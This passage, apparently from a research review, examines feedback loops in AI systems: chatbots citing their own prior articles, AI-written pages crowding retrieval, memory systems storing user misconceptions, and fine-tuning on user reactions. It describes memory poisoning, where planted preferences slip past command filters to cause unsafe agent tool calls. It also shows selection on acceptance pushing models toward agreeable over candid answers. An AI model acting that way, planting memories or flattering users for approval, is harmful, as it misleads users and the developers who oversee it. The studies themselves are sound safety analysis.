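To find the reason, Druck and Smith examined the citations from that second round. Self-authored articles had a citation rate of 38.9%, compared with 7.4% for original pages by people and 9.4% for original pages that a detector attributed to AI. Part of the gap could reflect quality, because the self-authored articles answered the question more directly. So the researchers had GPT-5.2 score every page on eight qualities and kept only those with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance. Among these 193 pages, the citation rates were 38.2% for self-authored articles and 13.3% for original pages. In a regression that controlled for all eight scores, self-authorship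 added about 26 percentage points to a page's citation rate, while AI authorship in general added nothing.

Druck and Smith suggest that models favour their own work. Laurito, Davis and colleagues had earlier reported a similar preference in *AIs Favoring AIs*, where models chose between products or papers that a person or a model had described. But the model may cite its own article because doing so is an easy way to support its next answer. The article summarises what the model concluded from nearly the same sources, so it covers almost everything that answer will contain. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they can't separate a preference for the content from a preference for the style. A test in which the model reads its own prose arguing for a different answer would help separate the two.

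The effect also occurred in models from companies other than OpenAI. In the replace-one design, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended in collapse on 91.7% of comparison questions and 97.8% of advice questions, and Gemini 3 Pro on 80.0% and 68.9%. Gemini may be somewhat more resistant, but most of the confidence intervals overlapped in comparisons on the same questions. Questions whose initial answers were longer and more varied were less likely to collapse, though the correlation was modest.

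The simulation is better evidence about what a model does with its own pages than about how often it will retrieve them. The replace-one design guarantees the new article a place in the context, and the researchers tested Gemini and Claude only in this design. The search design makes articles compete for a place, but nobody else publishes anything during its thirty rounds. On the real web, new reviews and news stories would keep arriving, and most answers would never be published as web pages. Druck and Smith say they have not shown that collapse is already happening. They work for Graphite, which sells services that help clients get found by search engines and chatbots, so the company benefits from interest in what chatbots cite. They have published the raw data from their experiments.

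### How often chatbots cite AI-written pages

Druck and Smith also ran a detector, GPTZero, on the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions. It classed 38.9% of the pages as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. These figures depend on the detector's accuracy, and they include pages that it labelled a mixture of human and AI writing.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of several AI search engines that also relied on a detector, found a much lower share, about 16% overall and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The choice of questions probably explains some of the difference. Most of Druck and Smith's questions are about which product, business or place is best. In June, the AI-written share was 45.8% for those questions and 27.5% for advice questions. The treatment of mixed pages may explain more. Nobody has run both methods on the same citations, so the true share for ordinary questions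 remains uncertain.

It is also unclear whether the engines filter out such pages or favour them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that the sites Google's summaries cite are more credible than those on the first page of results beside them, and that nearly 30% of the cited sites don't appear on that page. This suggests that Google selects sources for the summaries separately, which could weaken the loop. But *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit by Kakimov and colleagues in which AI Overviews cited AI-written documents more often than human-written ones on topics such as health and money, even at the same search rank.

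Citations are an imperfect record of which pages influenced a summary. Xu and colleagues broke the summaries into 98,020 separate claims and found that the cited pages didn't support 11% of them.

### Stable accuracy, different sources

A company that monitors only whether its assistant's answers are correct could miss a complete change in where they come from. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, followed the change with three rates:

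- The pool contamination rate is the share of all available documents that AI wrote.
- The exposure contamination rate is the AI-written share of the top ten search results.
- The citation contamination rate is the AI-written share of the documents that the answer cites.

Researchers at the South Korean search company Naver took 1,000 search queries with known answers and collected ten web pages for each from Google. They then had a small model, GPT-5-nano, imitate a content farm by combining the pages into new articles and adding keywords that would help them rank. The researchers added these articles to the pool one at a time, up to twenty per query, and compared BM25 with a ranker based on GPT-5-nano.

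| AI share of the pool | Exposure, BM25 | Citations, BM25 | Accuracy, BM25 | Exposure, model ranker | Citations, model ranker | Accuracy, model ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 56% | 69% | 45% | 53% | 70% |
| 50% | 68% | 77% | 69% | 76% | 79% | 71% |
| 67% | 81% | 87% | 68% | 80% | 82% | 70% |

Random ranking would have made exposure equal to the AI share of the pool, but exposure was higher throughout. When AI-written articles made up 33% of the pool, there were only five for each query, so exposure could not exceed 50%, and nearly all of them reached the top ten. Accuracy hardly changed because 67% of the new articles contained the correct answer, compared with 52% of the original pages.

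In this experiment, GPT-5-nano wrote the articles from web pages, not from the system's earlier answers, so there was no loop. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a loop by running ten rounds in which five language models answered factual questions and each round's answers were added to the document collection. By the end, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results, yet the models answered about as many questions correctly as before. These results show more clearly than the GPT-5-nano experiment that a steady accuracy score can hide a large change in the retrieved documents.

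While the average error rate stayed stable, the questions split into two groups. In the early rounds, many wrong answers came with at least one retrieved document that contained the right one, so a reader who checked the sources, or a better model, could have found it. By the tenth round, the top five results almost always contained the right answer when the model was correct and almost never when it was wrong, which made the errors much harder to correct. Hardly any questions still switched between right and wrong answers.

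An accuracy score also doesn't measure whether sources are independent. If the router company's search returns five articles that all derive from one old chat, the assistant may be right as often as if five engineers had each written one. But a mistake in that chat would appear in all five articles, and their agreement would look like confirmation. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) reports that adding up to five documents of different kinds raised answer correctness by 0.11 to 0.24, depending on the model. Duplicates and paraphrases helped far less, and they made no significant difference once the researchers had removed documents that stated the answer outright.

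Accuracy tests need questions with a right answer, so they would never include the question about Twitch streamers, where the only effect is a loss of variety.

### Pages written for chatbots to repeat

Some people publish pages in the hope that chatbots will repeat them, a practice marketers call answer-engine or generative-engine optimisation. Druck and Smith say it usually targets comparison questions. Such material may be more effective on other sites than on a company's own. *User First Intelligence* describes controlled experiments in which AI search engines favoured third-party coverage over companies' own pages and social media more than Google did.

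Yu and colleagues' content-farm experiment gives a rough measure of how much mass-produced commercial pages can displace original ones. When twenty such articles competed with ten original pages, they took about 80% of the top ten places. In a second experiment, closer to propaganda, GPT-5-nano wrote engaging articles and then replaced true details with plausible false ones. Under BM25, these articles took 24% of the top ten places when they made up half of the pool and 19% when they made up two thirds. Under the model-based ranker, they always took less than 0.1%. The model that wrote the answers used almost none of the false articles that BM25 retrieved, and they accounted for at most 0.5% of its citations. Accuracy with BM25 still fell from 68.2% to 65.6%.

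The ranker may have rejected the false articles because they fitted the query less well, rather than because they were false. The same ranker had let the commercial articles fill most of the results, but GPT-5-nano built those from pages that Google had already ranked highly for the query. It wrote the false ones without seeing those pages. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that such a ranker can detect a falsehood in a page that fits the query well.

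These figures also don't predict how often a commercial chatbot repeats planted claims. Both experiments used small, closed collections in which AI-written articles eventually outnumbered the originals two to one, whereas a planted page on the web competes with everything else on the subject. A planted page creates a loop only if the chatbot's answer leads to further pages, for instance when a journalist copies the claim from the chatbot and the chatbot later finds the journalist's article, which looks like a second source.

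### Corrections placed in the corpus

The same path can repair mistakes. If an engineer at the router company sees a wrong answer, she can add a correction to the document store, and the assistant can use it for the next customer without retraining. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how well this works. Correction lag is the time between the correction and the change in the system's answers. Post-feedback performance is accuracy afterwards on other questions that call for the same correction.

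Corrections often fail at the retrieval step. A customer who writes "the internet keeps cutting out" may share no words with a technical note about the fault, even if another customer once asked nearly the same thing. Bang and colleagues' system, PatchRAG, therefore stores each correction with the question that prompted it. For a new question q, it gives stored correction i the score

Sᵢ(q) = λ · sim(q, qᵢ) + (1 − λ) · sim(q, cᵢ),

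where qᵢ is the earlier question, cᵢ is the supporting evidence, and sim measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The researchers set λ to 0.5, which gives both comparisons equal weight. The system then places the highest-scoring corrections in the model's context as worked examples.

They tested it on three sets of factual questions with a small open model, Llama 3 8B. The corrections used different wording from the test questions, so the system couldn't succeed by matching words. Its average score rose from 52.6 to 62.3. A comparison system fine-tuned on the same corrections improved from 52.5 to 57.3 and took much longer to do so. Ordinary retrieval, which compares the new question only with the evidence, barely benefited from the corrections on the one dataset where they tried it.

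Wrong corrections spread as readily as right ones. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, PatchRAG scored 44.8 before the experts' corrections and 52.5 after them when it had to find the supporting evidence itself. When half of the corrections contained a wrong answer, it scored 42.6, lower than with no corrections. It scored about the same, 42.4, when the store held both a right and a wrong correction for the same question.

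Bang and colleagues compared the system's performance just before and after a batch of corrections. They leave open how to reconcile corrections that accumulate and conflict over the years. A correction that was right when the engineer wrote it can become wrong after a router software update, and the assistant will keep using it until someone removes it.

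## Memory kept between conversations

Persistent memory is kept for one person or one agent across chats, whereas a company's document store usually serves every customer. Suppose a customer tells the router assistant that a red light means the line is down. The assistant replies that the cause is more likely a faulty power adapter, and the customer leaves without saying whether that helped. A memory system turns this chat into a note and supplies the note in later chats. This process has six steps, and information can be lost at each one.

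| Step | In the example | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The system takes in the chat | What happened afterwards, such as whether a new adapter fixed the fault |
| Extract | A model writes "Red light: customer's line is down" | The assistant's correction, and the fact that the customer was guessing |
| Store | The system files the note under the customer's account | The date and the original wording |
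| Merge or rewrite | Together with a later complaint about slow evenings, the note becomes "Customer has an unreliable line" | The separate events behind the conclusion |
| Retrieve | The customer asks which router to buy, and the system finds the note | Useful notes that share no words with the question |
| Place in the prompt | The note appears in a list of facts about the customer | Any sign of how certain it is |

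### How current systems do it

OpenAI says the separate notes ChatGPT used to save tended to become outdated. A background process now maintains ChatGPT's memory and updates entries as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's own scores, in which long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. According to OpenAI, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory made from it, so a user who wants to remove something has to delete both.

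Claude used to summarise conversations after they ended. It now writes short topic files during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Users can read, edit or delete each file. By default, Claude doesn't save information about sensitive subjects such as health or politics.

Some agents also save skills, which are procedures they can reuse in later tasks. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two open-source personal agents that do this. In Hermes-Agent, a background process rewrites the user's profile and the agent's notes. OpenClaw keeps its memory as text files in its workspace.

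Chat assistants often skip the retrieval step. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that system prompts extracted from such products suggest the assistants usually place a fixed set of memories at the start of every conversation. An audit cited in *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found assistants storing memories without any action by the user, and these memories often described psychological traits.

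Rewriting saves space at a price. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, cite measurements by Zahn and Chana in which condensing a model's context lost 60% of the facts in it. Other systems let notes fade. One rule, which Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, gives each note the weight

w(Δτ) = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ),

where Δτ is the time since the system last retrieved the note successfully, η sets how long notes last and κ sets whether they fade mostly early or late. The system drops or archives a note when its weight falls below a threshold. This removes notes nobody needs, but it can also create a small feedback loop of its own. Every retrieval resets the clock, so a wrong note about a common fault could survive for years while a correct one about a rare fault disappears.

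### The mistake without the correction

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) measured how these systems handle a user's mistaken belief. Its benchmark, MIST, has 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas. For each one, language models wrote a short conversation in which a user expresses a misconception and an assistant responds. The model under test then answered the question with no context, after the full conversation, or with notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from the conversation. The main score is the share of questions on which the model switched to the user's wrong answer when given the conversation or the notes, counting only questions it answered correctly with no context. The results for GPT-5.2 were as follows:

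| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

With Mem0, GPT-5.2 correctly answered only 55.7% of the moral questions, which each had only two possible answers. On these questions, all five models' rates of agreeing with users at least tripled with one or more of the memory systems. Models may already tend to agree with users because developers trained them on ratings, but the weights were the same in every condition, so the increase must come from the memory system.

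The conversations were artificial, though most human raters found them at least partly realistic. The gap between the two kinds of question is harder to interpret, because a model might treat a moral view, but not a mistake about chemistry, as a preference to respect. However, Bensal and colleagues chose dilemmas that had broad agreement, so the switched answers were wrong by most people's standards.

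Most of the damage seems to happen during extraction. Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 notes per moral question, and these recorded what the user had said. The rate was therefore almost the same whether the assistant in the earlier conversation had supported the misconception (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). Zep's notes keep more of what the assistant said, and with them a challenge lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. A correction reached the later conversation reliably only if it came from the user. When the user accepted the challenge and took the claim back, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

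The way the system presents the material also matters. Bensal and colleagues put either the full conversation or the extracted notes into a prompt, and either labelled the text as memories or barely introduced it. The table shows how often the model adopted the user's error on moral questions.

| | Minimal introduction | Labelled as memories |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the full conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
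| Extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Even the complete conversation, which included the assistant's objections, misled the model more often under the label. But the notes misled it more often than the conversation did under either introduction.

Shortening the conversation doesn't appear to be the cause. When the researchers replaced the notes with summaries, the error rate was lower at every summary length and showed no consistent trend as the summaries got shorter. In a test of possible repairs to Mem0, summaries that covered both speakers cut the error rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 12.8%, still about twice the rate with the full conversation. Performance on a separate memory test improved slightly. The summaries had no way of reconciling old information with new, so they would probably get worse as a user's history grew.

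Another fix labelled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would record them. The rate fell to 20.3%, but the notes often presented the objection as the user's belief. A different fix, a simple warning that memories may contain misconceptions, reduced the rate to 26.5%.

True beliefs pass through the same steps. When the simulated user was right and the model had first been wrong, the model switched to the right answer on 72–87% of moral questions and 38–43% of the others. Bensal and colleagues conclude that memory corrects answers as readily as it corrupts them, but while extraction greatly increased the spread of errors in these tests, there is little sign that it did the same for corrections. The 72% comes from the full conversation without any memory system. GPT-5.2 answers about 190 of the 200 moral questions correctly with no context, so only about ten are left to correct,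 and the difference between 72% and 87% is one or two questions. On science and medicine, the notes corrected about as many answers as the conversation did.

### What an agent saves on its own

In MIST, the memory system always processed the conversation. Mao and colleagues studied agents that may or may not save anything. In one of their tasks, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and wants a method called Sentimental Archiving, which keeps everything. The agent writes in the user's profile that they prefer this method. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent writes one with instructions to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

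The benchmark, PASB, contains 1,600 such tasks, and the researchers ran it on sixteen models in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. Between the two chats, they erased everything except what the agent had saved. Another model scored each of the three answers in the second chat from 1 to 5 on four measures, including whether the answer sided with the user's claim and whether it treated the claim as fact. A run failed on a measure if any of its answers scored 3 or more, and the overall failure rate is the average of the failure rates on the four measures.

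The failure rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. The second figure is well above zero because a model can give an answer that fits the claim without having seen it. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning a passing opinion into the user's philosophy. In 25.0% of runs, the agent left out where the claim came from.

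The runs were not assigned at random, so the 32.5-point gap does not isolate the effect of saving. A model that readily agrees with users probably saves more of their claims and also gives more answers that happen to fit them. Wording also affects what is saved. Hermes-Agent saved 74% of claims that the user presented as a written note, but only 23% of the same claims presented as opinions. The gap is 28.4 points between runs of the same task and 25.3 points between runs of the same model and framework, but neither comparison removes every difference between the runs.

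Better evidence comes from tests on a single model, MiniMax-M3, in which the researchers interfered with saving. In one test, they strongly instructed the agent not to save the claim. Under Hermes-Agent, the share of runs with a saved claim fell from 22.8% to 14.2%, and the failure rate fell from 35.3% to 29.3%.

The reduction in saving is too small to explain that drop. Without the instruction, runs that saved nothing failed 30.0% of the time, which implies a rate of about 53% for runs that saved the claim. Even if saving caused the whole 23-point gap, preventing it in 8.6% of runs would have lowered the failure rate by only 2 points, and the actual drop was 6. The OpenClaw figures are similar, with an expected drop of 1.6 points and an actual drop of 6.6. The instruction must have had some other effect too. It may have made the remaining notes more cautious, since the agent also overstated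 the claim in a smaller share of runs.

In another test, the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note. After two such requests, the failure rate under Hermes-Agent fell from 35.3% to 29.9%, although three quarters of the saved claims were still somewhere in the notes. Taking the claim back in conversation, without mentioning the note, helped less. On follow-up questions in the same domain as the claim, it lowered the rate from 36.3% to 33.6%, while asking the agent to edit the note lowered it to 30.3%.

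Retractions worked far better in MIST, probably because of their timing. Mem0 extracted its notes from a conversation that already contained the retraction, whereas the agents in PASB had written theirs before the user changed position. Editing worked better than retraction, so the notes themselves probably cause some of the failures. It is unclear how many, because these tests cover one model and none of them isolates the effect of saving.

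Newer models fail much less often. Under Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6 Sol. Across four model families, the latest generation failed in 40.8% of runs with a saved claim and 16.8% of runs without one. The rates for their predecessors were 75.9% and 47.3%. Mao and colleagues emphasise that the failure rate is now 2.4 times as high in runs with a saved claim as in runs without one, up from 1.6 times. But the gap between the two rates has narrowed from 28.6 to 24.0 percentage points, and the latest models also save such claims less often.

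All these rates depend on the judge model. In a sample of 50 tasks, its scores were within one point of the human label on 88% of answers. That is not very close, because a single point can decide whether a run fails.

### Notes that turn up in the wrong place

An accurate memory can still do harm if the model applies it to something unrelated. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 cases in which memories from one area of life could leak into an answer about another, and 200 in which a stored belief could bias an answer that should be neutral. The median failure rates were 53% and 98%, respectively. These rates don't estimate failures in ordinary use, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made several models fail, and counted a case as failed if one answer in three was bad. When they shuffled the memories among the cases,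 the leakage rate fell to between a half and a twelfth of what it had been.

Their tests of retrieval are more informative about design, because they compare different settings on the same cases. When the system supplied only memories that were similar enough to the question, leakage fell from 50% to zero and bias towards stored beliefs fell from 88% to 14%. But the system then failed to use helpful memories in 97% of the cases that needed them, up from 20%. When a second model picked out the relevant memories instead, that failure rate was only 27%, but leakage fell only to 31% and bias hardly changed. A relevance filter can't be expected to remove a mistaken belief about the subject of the question, because that belief is relevant.

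Notes applied in the wrong context matter more when the model acts as well as writes. An agent acts through tool calls, which are commands to other software, and the model fills in each command's settings. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who skims novels. An agent that remembers this might choose the "quick" check over the "comprehensive" one before merging a large product catalogue.

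Their benchmark, MemDrift, has 105 scenarios of this kind. Each comes with one set of memories that expresses a trait such as impatience or thrift in private life, and a neutral set of similar length. For each set, the researchers measured the share of important settings that changed for the worse compared with a run without memories. Across eight models, this share was 0.38–0.83 with the trait memories and 0.05–0.12 with the neutral ones.

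MemDrift is a worst case by design, because the researchers revised each scenario up to four times to produce the largest shift in GPT-5.2. The memories sometimes shared words with the settings. When Dabas and colleagues gave each scenario the memories from another scenario about the same trait, without any shared words, the effect was 85% as large in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% as large in GPT-5.4. So the effect doesn't require matching words, but they can account for more than half of it.

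The researchers also scanned the descriptions of 6,062 publicly available tools and flagged 10% as having vulnerable settings. They could produce a shift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 others. Three memory systems made the problem harder to avoid by dropping a preference's context when storing it, so a habit of skimming novels can reach the model as a general preference for speed. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of degraded settings from 0.50 to 0.33.

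A tool setting is easy to check, but Fang and colleagues looked for changes that a reader of the answer might miss. They collected 422 questions that call for judgement and should have the same answer whoever asks them, then told the models something irrelevant about the user, such as age or occupation. A second model labelled each step of the reasoning with the value it was based on, such as preventing harm or personal feeling. In all four models tested, every kind of attribute changed the sequence of values more than meaningless filler did, although the final answers often still looked plausible.

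### Learning from results

The same memory system can make an agent better at its job if what it stores depends on results. Tablan and colleagues tested this on 97 simulated requests to a bank. The agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents, and it succeeded only if the customer's records ended up correct. It attempted each request four times.

One version of the agent had no memory. A second was told after each conversation whether it had succeeded, and a third was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The agents with memory then wrote a rule in the form "when this happens, do that". If an agent had failed and didn't know the right actions, it could only record what to avoid. The system discarded anything an agent tried to save during the conversation, so that a customer's confident mistake couldn't go directly into memory.

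The table shows the average success rate over the four attempts. In the last column, each model used the finished store that the other model had built from corrections, without adding to it.

| Model | No memory | Outcomes only | Outcomes and corrections | The other model's store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | – | 39.7% | 31.4% |

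On the first attempt, the versions with and without memory performed about equally well. By the fourth, Claude Sonnet 5 with corrections succeeded on 48 requests, up from 26, with no change in its weights. Even the weaker model's store helped the stronger model, because it contained solutions to some requests the stronger model had never completed alone.

Tablan and colleagues argue that the store doesn't just hold the answers to the test, because the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent still has to recognise which rule applies, and because the rules also help a different model. The benefit to a different model is weaker evidence than it looks, since written instructions for a particular request would help any model that could follow them. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to handle recurring requests, but it doesn't test new kinds of request.

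The feedback was also always right, whereas real feedback can be wrong, as when a customer confirms that a problem is solved and finds out the next day that it isn't. In the retrieval experiments with PatchRAG, the system performed worse with a store in which half the corrections were wrong than with no corrections, and a store of rules could have the same weakness. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system they tested, and they ran each condition only once.

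### Preferences stored as numbers

Memory can take forms other than text. A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes words, and adding a fixed list (a steering vector) to them can shift its answers in a particular direction. Dabas and colleagues found that stored traits have a similar effect. In Llama 3.3 70B, memories about impatience or thrift moved the activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be impatient or thrifty. Pushing the activations the opposite way restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 tool calls where the memories had caused an error.

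Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, built a memory that consists only of such a vector. Users often react to a first answer with a request such as "make it shorter" or "show the derivation". For each past conversation s, the method records the activations for the first answer, hₛ,₀, and for an answer after the user's reaction, hₛ,₁. It averages the differences over the user's S conversations,

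v = (1/S) Σₛ (hₛ,₁ − hₛ,₀),

and adds αv to the activations whenever the model answers that user again, where α sets the strength. Requests that belong to one conversation should largely cancel out in the average, leaving the changes that the user asks for repeatedly.

The researchers tested the method on 40 simulated users, and another model judged which answers each user would prefer. On new topics, the best version raised Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1364 to 1605 on the Elo scale used in chess. A lead of that size predicts winning about 80% of direct comparisons. But in a check on five users, other users' vectors scored only 32 to 72 points lower than the user's own, so much of the gain may come from changes that most users would welcome.

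The method needs access to the model's activations, so a company that runs its own model could use it, but customers who reach a model only through text can't. The vector would then alter the model's answers without appearing in the prompt or the weights, so an auditor who compares the stored state before and after a change in behaviour would need to include the vector.

### Notes that other people write

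An assistant that reads emails, web pages or shared files may save content to memory that came from neither the user nor the assistant. Lam and colleagues call it memory poisoning when someone plants such content deliberately. They argue that an error in ordinary retrieval stays within a single retrieval step, whereas a false note in memory persists and can distort later notes derived from it. They propose that one part of the system write notes and a separate part check them. The checking part would compare new notes with trusted facts, restrict who can add or read notes, and let old ones expire. The design is theoretical, and the checks would take time and might reject legitimate updates.

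Dabas and colleagues point out that someone able to write to an agent's memory could cause unsafe tool calls by planting ordinary personal preferences, without including any instruction. A filter that searches for commands would probably let them through.

The memory store that Tablan and colleagues tested can be shared by every agent connected to it, so one bad rule could affect many users. Their system has a filter for malicious contributions, but the experiments didn't include any. Claude's memory has a narrower reach in one respect, because Anthropic keeps a separate memory for each project, which should stop a note from one project's documents from appearing in another. Users can also look through their topic files for entries that don't belong, although to find a planted one they would have to notice that a plausible preference was never theirs.

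## Logged interactions used in later training

A note in memory affects one customer's chats, and the customer can usually delete it. If the router company fine-tunes its next assistant on those chats, they change the model's weights, which affects every customer. Nobody can then look up which chat taught the model to blame the power adapter. To correct this, the company has to retrain the model or go back to an older version.

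Before training, the company has to decide which chats went well. Few users say this directly, so it has to rely on ambiguous signals.

| Signal | Usual reading | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or heart | The answer was good | The answer was flattering |
| Edit to the output | The changed part was wrong | The user prefers another style |
| Accepted code | The code works | The user hasn't tested it yet |
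| Retry | The answer was poor | The user wants several versions to choose from |
| Follow-up message | It says what was right or wrong | The user is being polite |
| Abandoned chat | The user gave up | The user got what they needed |

GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train models on data from individual users of Copilot, its programming assistant, unless they opted out. This data may include suggestions that users accepted or changed, ratings, the code around the cursor, file names and how users move around a project.

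The simplest way to train on these signals is to fine-tune the model on outputs that users accepted. A developer can also train a reward model, a second model that predicts how users would react to any answer. In reinforcement learning, the original model writes new answers and is adjusted towards those that score well. The reward model can score these answers even though no user has seen them. A developer that releases new versions often enough can skip the reward model and use reactions to the current version directly as rewards.

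### What the providers' terms allow

The current rules for three of the largest chatbots are in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. The table compares them with Copilot's.

| Company | When it may train on consumers' chats | If the user has declined | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
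| OpenAI | Unless the user opts out | A rating still releases the whole conversation | Excluded by default |
| Anthropic | If the user allows it | A rating still releases the whole conversation | Separate terms |
| Google | While the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Feedback still releases up to 24 hours of chats | Work accounts may have separate terms |
| GitHub | Unless the user opts out | No training | Excluded |

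Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules, regardless of the user's training settings. Google may turn chats into anonymised data to improve its services, whatever settings the user chooses. GitHub doesn't train on stored private code, but it may use the parts that Copilot processes while someone is working on them.

According to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), Anthropic used to train on users' chats only if they agreed, but in 2025 it switched to using them unless users refused. Existing users had to choose by 8 October to keep using Claude (Anthropic, 2025). According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company keeps data for five years if the user agrees to its use in training, so a chat could influence several later versions of Claude.

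These rules affect whose reactions influence later training. People who have opted out of training contribute a conversation only when they rate it, so all the data from that group comes from rated chats. If a provider excludes business customers' chats from training but sells them the same model, those customers' employees use a model shaped by consumers' reactions. The terms cover which chats a provider may use, but not how it decides what a good answer is.

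### Why selection acts as a reward

Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that fine-tuning a model only on outputs that users accepted is a form of reinforcement learning, even if the developer regards it as cleaning the data.

Their proof compares fine-tuning with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that adjusts a model's weights to raise its average reward. Let R be 1 if the user accepts output y for input x and 0 otherwise. From N logged outputs, REINFORCE estimates the direction in which the average reward rises fastest as

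(1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ),

where ∇ log π is the change in the weights that makes an output more likely most quickly. Rejected outputs have R = 0 and drop out of the sum. If N₊ outputs remain, the estimate equals

(N₊/N) · [(1/N₊) Σ ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)], summed over accepted outputs.

The expression in square brackets is the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted outputs moves the weights, so the two methods push the model the same way and differ only in step size. The match is this simple only when the outputs come from the model that the developer is training. If the data also includes outputs of earlier versions, Corrêa and colleagues show that those outputs are weighted differently in the calculation.

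The reward is acceptance, whatever the user's reason for it. Suppose a model gives an agreeable answer half of the time and a candid one the other half, and users accept 60% of the agreeable answers and 50% of the candid ones. In each round the developer refits the model to the accepted outputs, and the new model reproduces their proportions exactly. If s is the share of agreeable answers, the next share is

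s′ = 0.6s / (0.6s + 0.5(1 − s)),

so the odds s/(1 − s) grow by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 each round.

| Rounds | Odds of an agreeable answer | Share of agreeable answers | Answers that users accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 55% | 55.5% |
| 5 | 2.49 | 71% | 57.1% |
| 10 | 6.19 | 86% | 58.6% |

Users in this example accept half of the candid answers, so they don't dislike candour. A manager who watched only the acceptance rate would see it rise by 3.6 points over ten rounds and miss the fall in candid answers from a half to a seventh of the total.

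The growth depends on training only on accepted outputs. If half of each round's training data were a fixed set with equal numbers of agreeable and candid answers, the agreeable share would level off at about 54%.

### Five generations with an exact checker

Corrêa and colleagues also tested how far selection can improve a model. They used Qwen3 4B, a small open model, and three kinds of planning puzzle: rearranging stacks of blocks (Blocksworld), directing robots on Mars (Rovers) and pushing boxes around a warehouse (Sokoban). The model attempted 1,000 tasks of each kind, and a program checked whether each plan worked. They then fine-tuned the next generation of the model on the valid plans from all earlier generations, keeping only the shortest valid plan for each task.

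After five generations, the number of solved tasks had risen by 196% in Blocksworld, 401% in Rovers and 196% in Sokoban, averaged over three runs. In Blocksworld, it rose from 52 to 154. A comparison model trained on both its valid and invalid plans solved only 79 Blocksworld tasks, although it had 4,017 training examples in the last round, compared with 356 for the model trained only on valid plans.

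The researchers tested each generation on the same tasks that supplied its training data, so some of the gain may come from remembering plans that an earlier generation found by luck. They point to the longer plans of later generations as evidence that the model learned more than a few tricks. In Blocksworld, the original model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35.

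A checker like this one never accepts a plan that fails, but users do accept wrong answers that look convincing, and the experiment doesn't show how much improvement would remain despite these mistakes. Corrêa and colleagues warn that when users do the selecting, the reward is unwritten and hard to inspect. This reward might conflict with the model's safety training, and a bias in what people accept could build up over the generations. The selection can also happen without a company's logs, because people post the outputs they like and developers later collect those pages as training data.

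### Training a chatbot on hearts

Meta has tried training its own chatbot on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a reply. They chose it over thumbs up and thumbs down partly because it was the best sign that a new user would still be active in the second week. This is only a correlation, because people who already like a chatbot probably give more hearts and come back more often.

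Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart. The team trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one, using a million examples in which they raised the proportion with hearts to 10%. They counted every reply without a heart as a negative example, even if it was useful. The model still predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use.

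The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
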